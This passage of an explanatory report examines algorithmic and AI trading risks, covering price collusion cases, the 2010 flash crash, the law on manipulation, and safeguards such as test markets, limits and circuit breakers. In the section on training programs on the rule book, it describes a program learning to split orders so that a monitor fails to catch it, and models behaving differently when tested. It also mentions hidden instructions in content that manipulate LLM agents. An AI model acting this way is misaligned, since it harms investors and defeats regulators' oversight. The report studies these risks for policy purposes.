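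Dealers who use only even eighths move their prices in steps of 25 cents, so the gap between the best buying and selling prices can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, twice the $125 minimum possible with Nasdaq's 12.5-cent price step. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or the other usual influences on dealers' prices, and they asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

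Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a follow-up study, Christie, Jeffrey Harris and Schultz found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths on 27 May, and that the average gap in those shares fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. The cost of dealing in these shares had not halved overnight, so cost is a poor explanation for the earlier, wider gaps.

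The US Justice Department sued 24 dealer firms in July 1996 and settled at once. It described a convention under which any dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart would quote only even eighths. A dealer who wanted to use an odd eighth first had to narrow that gap, which made trading riskier. Traders complained by phone to people who broke the convention, and some refused to deal with them. The firms did not admit wrongdoing, but they agreed to record a sample of their traders' calls. In August, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, reported that the convention was widespread and that the dealers' association had failed to police it. Dealers later paid investors more than $1 billion to settle a private lawsuit.

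Sanford Grossman, Merton Miller and colleagues disagreed, arguing in 1997 that prices cluster at round fractions in many competitive markets. Such clustering could explain why dealers preferred even eighths, but it less easily explains why almost all the dealers in a share dropped that preference together.

The dealers were people, and because they talked by phone, their collusion was not purely tacit. The case is still relevant to learning systems because the collusion lasted among far more competitors than in the simulated cartels. Every dealer could see the others' quotes, and the convention was simple enough that anyone could tell when someone broke it.

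### Petrol stations with pricing software

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened when pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in about 2017. Their paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first appeared in 2020, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 2024. Germany is a good place to study this because stations must report every price change to the competition authority, which makes the prices public almost immediately.

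The economists had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures changed at about the same time.

A station might buy the software when it already expected higher profits, so comparing adopters with other stations would not be enough to measure the software's effect. Assad and her co-authors therefore used the decisions of brand headquarters. If most of a brand's other stations have adopted the software, a particular station is likely to adopt it too, for reasons unrelated to local conditions. This method works only if the brand did not make other changes that raised margins at the same time.

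The 2020 version reported these changes in the margin between the retail price and the wholesale cost of fuel:

| Stations | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | Up about 9% |
| Adopters with no local rival | No significant change |
| Two local rivals, only one of which adopted | No significant change |
| Two local rivals, both of which adopted | Up about 28% |

If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations without rivals. The 2024 version found a similar pattern in places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had adopted the software.

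Margins in the two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. The economists took this delay as a sign that the programs had learned to collude. A fixed rule, such as always matching a rival's price, would have affected prices sooner. But the delay might also have come from station managers adjusting the software's settings.

Inferring adoption from behaviour may mislabel stations. A chain could start changing prices more often without buying any software, and a station with the software could use it too cautiously to be detected. Random errors of this kind would usually hide a real effect.

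The other doubt is more serious because one of the three habits, a quick response to rivals, can raise prices by itself. Suppose a station cuts its price by 2 cents. If its rival takes three hours to respond, the station has three hours to win customers. If the rival responds in five minutes, the cut brings in almost nobody, and neither station has much reason to try one. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that pricing programs that follow fixed rules can raise prices above the competitive level in this way, without learning to collude.

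The German study is therefore good evidence that competing firms' software can raise prices in a real market, but weaker evidence that the software learned to do so. Each station in that market can also see its few rivals' prices, whereas informed traders seldom see one another's orders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of trading programs amplifying a fall in prices began with a large but ordinary sale on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. US regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September.

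| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund company's program begins selling, and high-frequency traders are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | High-frequency traders account for about 49% of trading, but buy only about 200 more contracts than they sell. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
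| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's safety system pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| About 2:51 pm | The fund company's program finishes. |

The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders were rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster, even though few people wanted to keep what it sold. The same company had once sold a similar quantity over more than five hours, using methods that took account of price and time.

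By 2:45 pm, the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had dropped to less than 1% of its level that morning. The fall spread to individual shares, where many market makers stopped trading or moved their prices far from the market. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their level moments earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

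Experts still disagree about who was responsible. The exchange that runs the E-Mini market replied that the fund company's orders made up less than 9% of trading while its program ran and only 1.3% of the day's total. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, used records that identified each trading account. An early version concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made prices more volatile by how they responded to the selling. The version published in 2017 reported that those traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days.

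In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He had used a customised program to spoof the market with large E-Mini sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but it remains unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

None of these accounts involves a program that taught itself to cause a crash. The fund company's program followed a crude rule, Sarao had his program built to deceive, and the high-frequency traders were mostly reducing their holdings. Their selling was closer to passive amplification than to the behaviour of Hall's Flo. The shortage of buyers was also temporary, since prices steadied after the five-second pause while the original seller still had contracts to sell.

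### A program that pushed closing prices

Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, amplified price moves on purpose. The SEC announced a case against Athena in October 2014, calling the case the first against a high-frequency trading firm for manipulation. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Nasdaq set each share's closing price in an auction at the end of the day. Shortly before the auction, it published any imbalance between the number of shares people wanted to buy and the number they wanted to sell at the close. The SEC found that from June to December 2009, Athena used these announcements to arrange a trade in the auction, then sent a burst of orders in the last two seconds before it.

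Suppose buyers in the auction want 30,000 more shares than sellers are offering, and the current price is $20. Athena agrees to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. In the last two seconds, it buys 10,000 in the ordinary market, paying $20.025 on average and pushing the price up to $20.05. The waiting buyers can absorb its 10,000 shares without the price falling back, so it sells them at $20.05 and makes $250. The firm could repeat this small gain in many stocks every day.

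According to the SEC, Athena's orders made up more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares during those final seconds. The firm's staff called the program "Gravy", and their emails showed that they knew it moved prices.

This trade follows the profit formula for shock amplification, with prices going up instead of down. Other people had already committed to buying, and Athena made them pay more. People designed the program, so the case does not show that a learning system would find the strategy. But the strategy would be much easier to learn than exploiting a financial crisis, because the auction happened every day, the exchange announced the imbalance, and the profit came within seconds of the first order.

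### Fast traders who follow large orders

A trader who profits from other people's forced sales first has to detect them. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2019), by Vincent van Kervel and Albert Menkveld, tested whether high-frequency traders can do this. The study matched high-frequency firms' trades in Swedish shares with the records of large institutions that had split big orders into many small pieces.

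The fast traders usually began by taking the other side of an institution's order, selling while it was buying, which made the order easier to complete. If the order continued for long enough, they often switched to buying as well. They did this with the orders that turned out to be best informed, where the institution also has the most to lose from being detected.

Robert Korajczyk and Dermot Murphy found similar behaviour in Canada, where a new regulation had made some high-frequency trading more expensive. When fast traders became less active, ordinary small trades cost more and large informed trades moved the price less.

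Both studies show that programs can detect large orders and trade ahead of the unfilled part. The studies are weaker evidence that this trading amplifies shocks. If an institution buys because it knows a share is underpriced, fast traders who copy it push the price towards its proper value sooner. The institution loses some of its profit, but the price need not overshoot the way it does when predatory traders follow a forced seller.

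Predictable orders do not always attract predatory traders. Hendrik Bessembinder and colleagues (2016) studied an oil fund that had to replace its futures contracts every month on dates it announced in advance. More traders took part on those days and the market became more liquid, which suggests they were competing to trade with the fund instead of ahead of it. This fits Brunnermeier and Pedersen's finding that announcing a sale can help a fund if other traders have enough spare capital.

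### Government bonds in 2026

A more recent example of amplification occurred in spring 2026 in the market for gilts, or UK government bonds. Energy prices jumped after war broke out between Israel, the United States and Iran, and investors began to expect higher interest rates. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the yield on two-year gilts rose by one percentage point, so their prices fell. Some of the hedge funds that borrow heavily to trade government bonds sold gilts. By the time of the meeting, they had cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%.

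In its July report, the Bank of England concluded that these sales had amplified the rise in yields, although the market continued to work. It compared the sales with those in the gilt crisis of autumn 2022, when pension funds and insurers had to sell. The hedge funds sold about twice as much in 2026 as those institutions did in 2022 before the Bank intervened. But the hedge funds spread their sales over a month, whereas the 2022 sales happened within a week and overwhelmed the market. Some hedge funds also bought gilts in March and April.

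The Bank attributes the 2026 sales to a change in hedge funds' expectations for interest rates and does not mention AI in connection with them. The comparison is still relevant to automated trading because the pace of selling mattered more than the amount. If trading systems responded to the same news within hours, a sale that buyers could absorb over a month might cause a crisis.

### How much trading do learning systems do?

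Traders have used learning programs for years, usually for a narrow task such as predicting short-term prices. The Dutch regulator described this kind of prediction in a 2023 report, which Hall cited.

Some large banks let learning programs split up clients' orders, a task called optimal execution. The Financial Times reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using a program called LOXM, trained on billions of real and simulated trades, to execute clients' share orders. In 2020, Royal Bank of Canada introduced Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning for the same task. These programs choose when to sell, like the two that learned to restrain each other in Koulouris and Campajola's simulation, but they cannot decide to bet on a crash.

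Newer and more independent systems are less widely used. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee reported in April 2026 that it had found little evidence of firms using advanced AI, which it defined as complex deep learning, generative AI and agents, in their main trading and investment activities. Firms had told the authorities that the possible harm outweighed the gain because such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected this balance to change as the technology improved, perhaps quickly. It also warned that a firm deciding whether to use agents might ignore the harm to everyone else, such as a market more prone to sharp movements.

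In July, the Bank still saw autonomous systems being used mainly for lower-risk work, but it thought trading firms might begin to rely on them directly if the systems started to beat traditional models in tests.

In the survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, most respondents had deployed agents of some kind, but fewer than 10% expected to have agents carrying out tasks such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

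Professional traders seem to agree. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for some time. They have an interest in believing this, but the surveys suggest the same.

Hong Kong may be adopting AI agents a little faster. Its securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that 30% already used agents, another 25% were testing them, and the uses included some trading-related activities. The regulator did not say that these agents chose trades by themselves.

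These surveys are a limited guide to the risk of collusion or shock amplification. They rely on what a fairly small number of firms choose to report, and they concentrate on agents, a category that may leave out a reinforcement learner that has been executing orders since 2020. This gap would matter because the programs that learned to collude in simulations were mostly simple Q-learners rather than advanced AI.

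### Amateurs with agents

Individual investors have been less cautious than banks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a growing number of people who let agents trade shares and cryptocurrencies and bet on future events in prediction markets. One of them, software engineer Jake Nesler, spent two and a half weeks teaching Anthropic's Claude his approach and gave it $100,000 of pretend money. The agent kept choosing safe, well-known shares, and Nesler repeatedly had to push it towards riskier trades. It later made about 7% in 30 days, compared with roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500, but one month is too short to tell skill from luck.

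Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports on a larger trial, Alpha Arena, which gave eight leading models $10,000 each in four two-week contests trading American technology shares. Together they lost about a third of their money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. An agent that can't reliably make money from ordinary trading is unlikely to find a profitable way to move the market, although the contests tested only models available by the spring of 2026.

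The contests also suggest that models from different companies may trade less alike than their similar training implies. With the same instructions, Grok made 158 trades while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. In the latest contest, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones. However, thousands of copies of one model could still all trade the same way at once.

The CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* argues that regulators are watching the wrong people. Its author studies rivers and had never traded before, but he used an AI coding tool to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock. He points out that official surveys count regulated firms, while people like him report to nobody. He also cites figures suggesting that AI agents run more than 30% of the accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction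 market. His point about monitoring is sound, but his prediction that such agents will soon dominate the world's main markets is speculative, and small accounts in a prediction market have little power to move government bonds.

### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

In late 2026, officials were still describing these behaviours as possibilities. On 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets and that AI trading could lead to collusion, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Five days earlier, Hall had also warned about what trading agents could do. The lack of a confirmed case is partly reassuring, since few firms let such systems choose trades. It is less reassuring as evidence that nothing has happened, because shock amplification and collusion would both be difficult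 to recognise.

An investigator looking for collusion needs to know what competition would have produced. In the example of the £112 share, someone who does not know the true value sees the price rise to £106 but cannot tell that competing traders would have pushed it to £108. The German economists could compare retail petrol prices with wholesale costs, and compare stations that had rivals with stations that had none. A share has no wholesale cost, and few financial markets have a monopolist to use for comparison.

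The cause is even harder to establish, because nobody can copy a real market the way Tran and Yu copied their simulated ones. An investigator could wait for a natural deviation, such as a fault that makes one firm's program trade too aggressively for an hour, and see how its rivals respond. But news would also be moving the price, and a few such accidents might not be enough to distinguish punishment from chance.

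If the programs had merely learned by mistake to trade too cautiously, investigators would find no punishment and nothing like the phone calls that helped to expose the Nasdaq dealers. A firm's records might show that its program could profitably have placed larger orders, but cautious orders are common and usually innocent.

When trading amplifies a shock, it is hard to tell an attack from self-protection. A program that sells during a fall may be exploiting forced sellers, reducing its own risk or responding to the same bad news as everyone else, and the orders can look identical. Investigators of the flash crash had detailed trading records but took almost five months to publish an explanation, which other experts then disputed. US authorities charged Sarao five years after the crash. Athena was easier to catch because it repeated the same trade almost every day and its staff wrote about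 what they were doing.

Regulators may not know which orders to examine. Trading records can identify the firm that sent an order but may not show whether a learning program generated it or what that program had learned. The firm may know little more. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. Two competing firms could therefore be running programs from the same supplier that behave the same way, without either firm knowing.

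## What can the law, regulators and trading firms do?

Regulators can already penalise a firm that fails to control its trading program, even if nobody at the firm meant any harm. Laws against manipulation and collusion are harder to apply, because legislators wrote most of them with human decisions in mind. Firms can also test and restrict their programs, but most available safeguards work better against shock amplification than against tacit collusion.

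### Manipulation without a manipulator

Under American law, whether trading counts as manipulation depends largely on what the trader was trying to do. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that moves a share's price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Its general ban on fraud requires intent to deceive or manipulate, although most federal courts also accept recklessness, which means ignoring an obvious risk. In futures markets, the traditional offence of price manipulation requires specific intent to create an artificial price. A cancelled order counts as illegal spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it when placing it.

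These rules are hard to apply to a learning program. Joseph Hall (2026), a lawyer writing for the legal news service Law360 (not the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall), observes that securities laws often assume an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. When he first made the argument in the summer of 2026, he described a hypothetical system that develops a manipulative strategy no human designed.

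The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers the effect of trading, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Trades count as manipulation if they are likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold the price at an artificial level. A trader has a defence if they can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but criminal prosecutions generally require proof of it. The regulation specifically mentions algorithmic traders who send misleading signals by entering orders "to initiate or exacerbate a trend".

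Suppose a firm trains a program only for profit, and the program learns to short 100,000 of the $100 shares before a fund's forced sale. As in the earlier example, the short sales help trigger other investors' stop-loss orders. The price falls to $95 instead of $97, and the firm makes $400,000. Its managers don't know about the strategy until an investigator tells them.

In the United States, the investigator would have to show that someone wanted to cause the stop-loss sales. The managers asked only for profit, and the law has no settled way of treating a program's learned policy as its owner's intent. The case would be stronger if the firm's simulations had shown the pattern and the managers had used the program anyway, since that could amount to recklessness. The SEC's case against Athena was easier because Athena's staff had discussed their program's effect in emails.

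A European investigator could start with the program's orders. The regulation's list of warning signs includes trades that make up a large share of the day's volume, positions that the trader quickly reverses, and price moves that soon reverse. The program's trades show all three if the market is small enough. But its sales were real, and the firm would argue that expecting the price to fall is a good reason to sell.

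Without the stop-loss orders, the investigator would have little basis for a case in either place. A firm that works out from public data that a fund must sell, and sells first, is probably trading lawfully, even though the fund receives $1 less for every share. The trade would probably be unlawful if the firm were the fund's broker and used the fund's confidential order.

### Collusion without an agreement

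Competition law has a different gap. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a claimant has to prove some kind of agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful".

EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. This category is broader than agreements, but it still requires some contact between the firms. The EU's Court of Justice has long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, it refused to treat similar prices as proof of collusion unless collusion was the only plausible explanation. UK law uses much the same test.

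Suppose two firms separately train programs to trade the £112 share, and each program learns to buy 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, so the sellers receive £106 a share instead of £108. The firms have never been in contact, and their programs respond only to past prices, which the law allows. If the programs buy less because of over-pruning, they are not even responding to each other.

Market abuse rules would not help the sellers much either, because a small order misleads nobody and no trader has a duty to buy more. The two programs could therefore cost the sellers £2 a share indefinitely without either firm breaking a rule.

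Contact between the firms would change this, even if it were indirect. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same online booking system. The system's operator had sent a message announcing a cap on discounts, and the court held that agencies that knew about the message and did not object could be presumed to have colluded. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Trading firms that buy programs from the same supplier could face similar claims, especially if the supplier pools their data.

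Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, warn that hidden instructions in digital content could manipulate LLM agents, and that rival firms could use these instructions as covert signals to coordinate prices. A firm that planted such signals would be communicating with its rivals in the ordinary legal sense.

The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing program instead of looking for an agreement. An investigator can run a program and force a rival to deviate, as in the audits described earlier, which isn't possible with a manager's thinking. A program that punished the deviation would be illegal whatever its owner had intended. This test would work on the Q-learners that set prices in Tran and Yu's study, but the ones that traded on private information would pass it, because they held back without punishing anyone.

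### Is the firm responsible anyway?

Prompers and his co-authors conclude that a company cannot avoid competition liability just because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the company could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome, and how it designed and supervised the system. Hall took a similar view of trading in his 2024 speech. He argued that a manager who chooses a complex network over a simpler model is responsible if the difference causes harm, and cannot use the excuse that the network behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it.

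Regulators can already penalize firms for weak controls without proving that anyone intended harm. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion, and the bank sold $1.4 billion before he cancelled it. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million for weak controls.

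EU and UK rules for algorithmic trading are more detailed. A firm must test its algorithms before using them, set limits on their orders, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. It must also make sure the algorithms do not contribute to disorderly markets or break the market abuse rules. A firm that let a program learn to set off stop-loss orders could therefore breach these rules even if nobody could prove manipulation.

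Knight's and Citigroup's mistakes were obvious within the hour, partly because they were so expensive. But a program that profits from a crash, or earns more by trading less aggressively, looks like a success to its owner. A duty to prevent malfunctions gives the firm little reason to investigate unexplained profits.

Some people worry that liability could go too far. A columnist for Mint, an Indian newspaper, imagined nine years ago that profit-seeking algorithms would learn to collude and thought the law could not address it. The columnist now believes that existing legal doctrine applies to such agents, and may apply too broadly. One reason to take this worry seriously is that a firm cannot tell from its profits whether its program is colluding. In the example of the £112 share, a program that is not colluding may buy only 3,000 shares because its estimate of the share's value is uncertain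 or its owner dislikes risk.

It is also unclear what a court should order the firm to do. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that courts could not sensibly tell a firm to ignore its rivals when setting prices. A court could instead forbid a firm to use its rivals' past prices in its pricing program, but a trading program needs past market prices for many innocent purposes.

A test based on what the firm could have predicted avoids punishing firms for bad luck. It becomes stricter over time, because each published simulation makes it harder for a firm to say that it could not have known. But on its own, the test gives firms a reason not to run simulations, since a firm that never runs one has no record of a warning. It works better alongside a duty to check the program for the behaviour before using it.

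### Training on the rule book

Hall suggested that firms train their trading systems to follow the rules. He cited a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. Regulators or exchanges could require a trading system's constitution to include their rule books. Hall expected that each firm would need a version suited to its own models and would have to repeat the training so that later learning did not overwrite it.

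This could suit an LLM agent, which can read a rule. Because a Q-learner can't, its developers have to turn the rule into a penalty, as Byrd did with spoofing. The program may then learn to avoid the penalty without giving up the conduct. As an invented example, suppose the strategy with the $100 shares earns $400,000, the trainer deducts $2 million whenever a monitor flags it, and the monitor flags half of all large short sales but few small ones.

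| What the program does | Chance that the monitor flags it | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts 100,000 shares in one order | 50% | $1,000,000 | −$600,000 |
| Shorts 5,000 shares in each of 20 orders | 5% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Does not trade | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The penalty stops the single large order but teaches the program to split it up, which moves the price just as far. Hall therefore wanted firms to test whether a system has learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. One way is to offer the program the same opportunity with the monitor on and then off, and compare its behavior.

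The main weakness of this test is that the program may recognise it. Breeden's June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. A simple learner can do this without understanding that it is being watched. If the monitor covers only one exchange, the program can learn that certain orders cost it money there but not elsewhere.

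Trading programs could collude tacitly even if every firm followed the rules, because the rules generally do not prohibit tacit collusion. Breeden raised the broader possibility of including public policy objectives in the agents' goals. For example, a firm could reduce a program's reward when the program's trades make prices less accurate. But the firm would give up profit that its rivals kept, so it would have little reason to go first.

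### Test markets with many agents

Firms in the EU and UK must already test trading algorithms away from the live market. Hall proposed test markets that contain many learning agents, since some behaviour appears only when they interact. A firm could place its program among simulated market makers, trend followers, forced sellers and rival learning agents, and look for profits that depend on other traders' losses or on rivals competing less aggressively.

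The firm has to guess how its rivals' programs work, because those programs are trade secrets. If it tests its program against copies of itself, it may find collusion that would disappear among real competitors, as it mostly did when Calvano and colleagues first matched programs that had not trained together. It may also miss collusion that would develop after weeks in the live market.

A regulator or exchange could solve part of this problem by asking several firms to submit their programs to a shared test. The organiser would have to stop the programs from learning during the test. Otherwise, competitors' programs could learn together, which is how the simulated cartels formed.

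The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building their own test market, the simulation of AI portfolio managers mentioned earlier. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), they will compare language models with managers that follow fixed rules, to see how each kind interprets information, allocates its money and responds to constraints. A BIS summary of the project says they also want to identify what makes agents act alike, examine amplification under stress and test interventions.

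These aims fit passive amplification but do not include collusion. Portfolio managers who choose how much of each asset to hold are also less suited to showing the order-by-order tactics of Hall's Flo.

### Searching for a hidden incentive

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank or fund would survive a bad scenario, so a trading program that profits from a crisis would do very well on one. Hall wanted tests that also show how a trading system would react, including any hidden tendency to amplify a shock.

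A tester could look for this tendency by changing one feature of a simulated crisis at a time. Suppose the $100 share drops to $97 in two versions of the market, and other investors have stop-loss orders at $96.50 in only one of them. A program that is only reducing its own risk should sell about the same amount in both. If a program sells much more when the stop-loss orders are present and buys back after they are triggered, its profit probably depends on triggering them.

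Testers cannot try every crisis. With only 20 market indicators and five possible levels for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and a computer checking a million a second would need three years. Hall pointed out that neural networks may not react smoothly, so good behaviour in two similar scenarios does not guarantee good behaviour in a scenario between them. He recommended adversarial searches, in which testers look for the conditions that produce the worst response. Another program can run the search, but it can find only conditions that the simulator can produce.

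Test results can also go out of date. A program that keeps learning may lose what it learned earlier or change its behaviour in response to its rivals, so Hall wanted testing to continue for as long as the program is in use.

### Limits on positions and losses

A limit on how much a program can buy or short works even if nobody knows what the program has learned. In the example of the $100 shares, suppose the firm lets its program short only 25,000 shares. The fund's forced sale then takes the price down to $96.75, which doesn't trigger the stop-loss orders at $96.50. The price therefore doesn't fall further to $95, and the program earns $75,000 instead of $400,000.

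A limit on each firm's position protects the market less when more programs use the same strategy. Four firms that each short 25,000 shares would push the price as far as one firm that shorts 100,000, and would trigger the same stop-loss orders. A firm cannot see its rivals' positions, so only a regulator or exchange could limit the firms' combined position.

More seriously, loss limits can create forced sellers, like the hundred funds in the earlier example. Hall, who recommended closely monitored loss limits, acknowledged that similar risk rules can produce correlated behaviour. Other programs can also learn where the limits are and profit by pushing prices past them.

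Neither kind of limit does much about collusion, since colluding informed traders make more money by trading less.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A kill switch stops one firm's program and cancels its waiting orders. A circuit breaker pauses a whole market, or trading in one asset, when the price moves too far. Both can work before anyone knows what caused the trouble. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause was enough for buyers to return.

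Hall wanted every deep trading algorithm to have a kill switch under human control. But stopping a program does not close its position, and someone may have to sell that position in a falling market. If the program is a market maker, stopping it also removes the prices it was offering. If many firms stop their programs in response to the same shock, the market could lose most of its liquidity within seconds, as parts of the US share market did in 2010.

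Breeden raised the idea of similar safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. According to Computer Weekly, the Bank of England and its partners are still considering whether they are needed. An official with only minutes to decide would struggle to tell faulty models from models reacting correctly to terrible news. Flo would also not be faulty in the usual sense, because it would be doing what its owner had rewarded.

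The best-known failure of a circuit breaker happened in China in January 2016. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the first day of the scheme, the index fell by 5%, and within minutes of trading restarting, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January, the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total before it closed for the day. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

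Once the market had fallen 5%, investors who needed cash that day had good reason to sell at once, because if they waited they risked being unable to sell at all. Each sale brought the 7% limit closer and gave other investors more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a mathematical model, published in 2024, that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit and more likely to reach it.

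Investors were also worried about a weaker currency and a slowing economy, so the scheme was not the only cause of the Chinese falls. The scheme's two limits were also unusually close together. American share markets pause for 15 minutes after falls of 7% and 13% and close after a fall of 20%. In March 2020 the American market reached the first limit on four days, and the pauses did not set off the same rush.

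Pausing trading in single assets can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns could not do so while trading in some of those shares was paused.

A learning program could make the magnet effect worse. The limits are public and fixed, so they are easier to learn than where other investors have placed stop-loss orders. If the index has fallen by 4.8%, a program might push it to the 5% limit because it has learned that others will rush to sell when trading restarts. Designers can reduce this risk by spacing the limits widely, and they could test a new rule against learning programs before introducing it.

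### The British supervisors in 2026

In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, the Bank would tend to raise any problem it found with the firms involved first, and then with regulators.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". The committee asked the FCA to explain how its rules apply to AI and when senior managers are accountable for harm. It also called for stress tests designed for AI, and asked the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud companies under direct supervision as "critical third parties" by the end of the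 year. The committee has no power to impose these recommendations, as the law firm HFW points out.

The Bank rejected the criticism in April. Breeden (2026) told the committee in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Bank was actively promoting responsible adoption and would not hesitate to act when justified. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was preparing AI scenarios for its wider stress testing and its cyber tests. She described the simulations of trading agents as separate work to find out when agents would herd and how to prevent it. The letter does not commit the Bank to testing individual firms' trading programs for the incentives that worried Hall.

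The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, directed her strongest criticism at the Treasury. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, quotes her as being "perplexed at the apparent inertia" over the critical third parties regime. A Treasury minister told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions during 2026. The regime would be of limited use against the behaviours that concern Hall, because it deals with failures in a supplier's service, and the service is still working when two firms' programs from the same supplier trade alike.

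By June, officials sounded more open to change. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said the regulator was rethinking its role, with more attention to system-wide risks. Six days later, Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) says this was the first time she had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation. Her own wording was more cautious, saying that more sophisticated governance and accountability "may be needed".

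In its November financial stability report, the Bank of England said that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had further shown how hard they are to control. The Financial Policy Committee called for safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents, according to Business Quarter. It recognised that harm could arise even when every system does what its owner intended. It also listed unanswered questions about liability and compensation, mainly concerning agents that act for consumers. Firms will need to record which system began a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. These records would also help anyone investigating a suspicious fall in prices.

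### International, European and American positions

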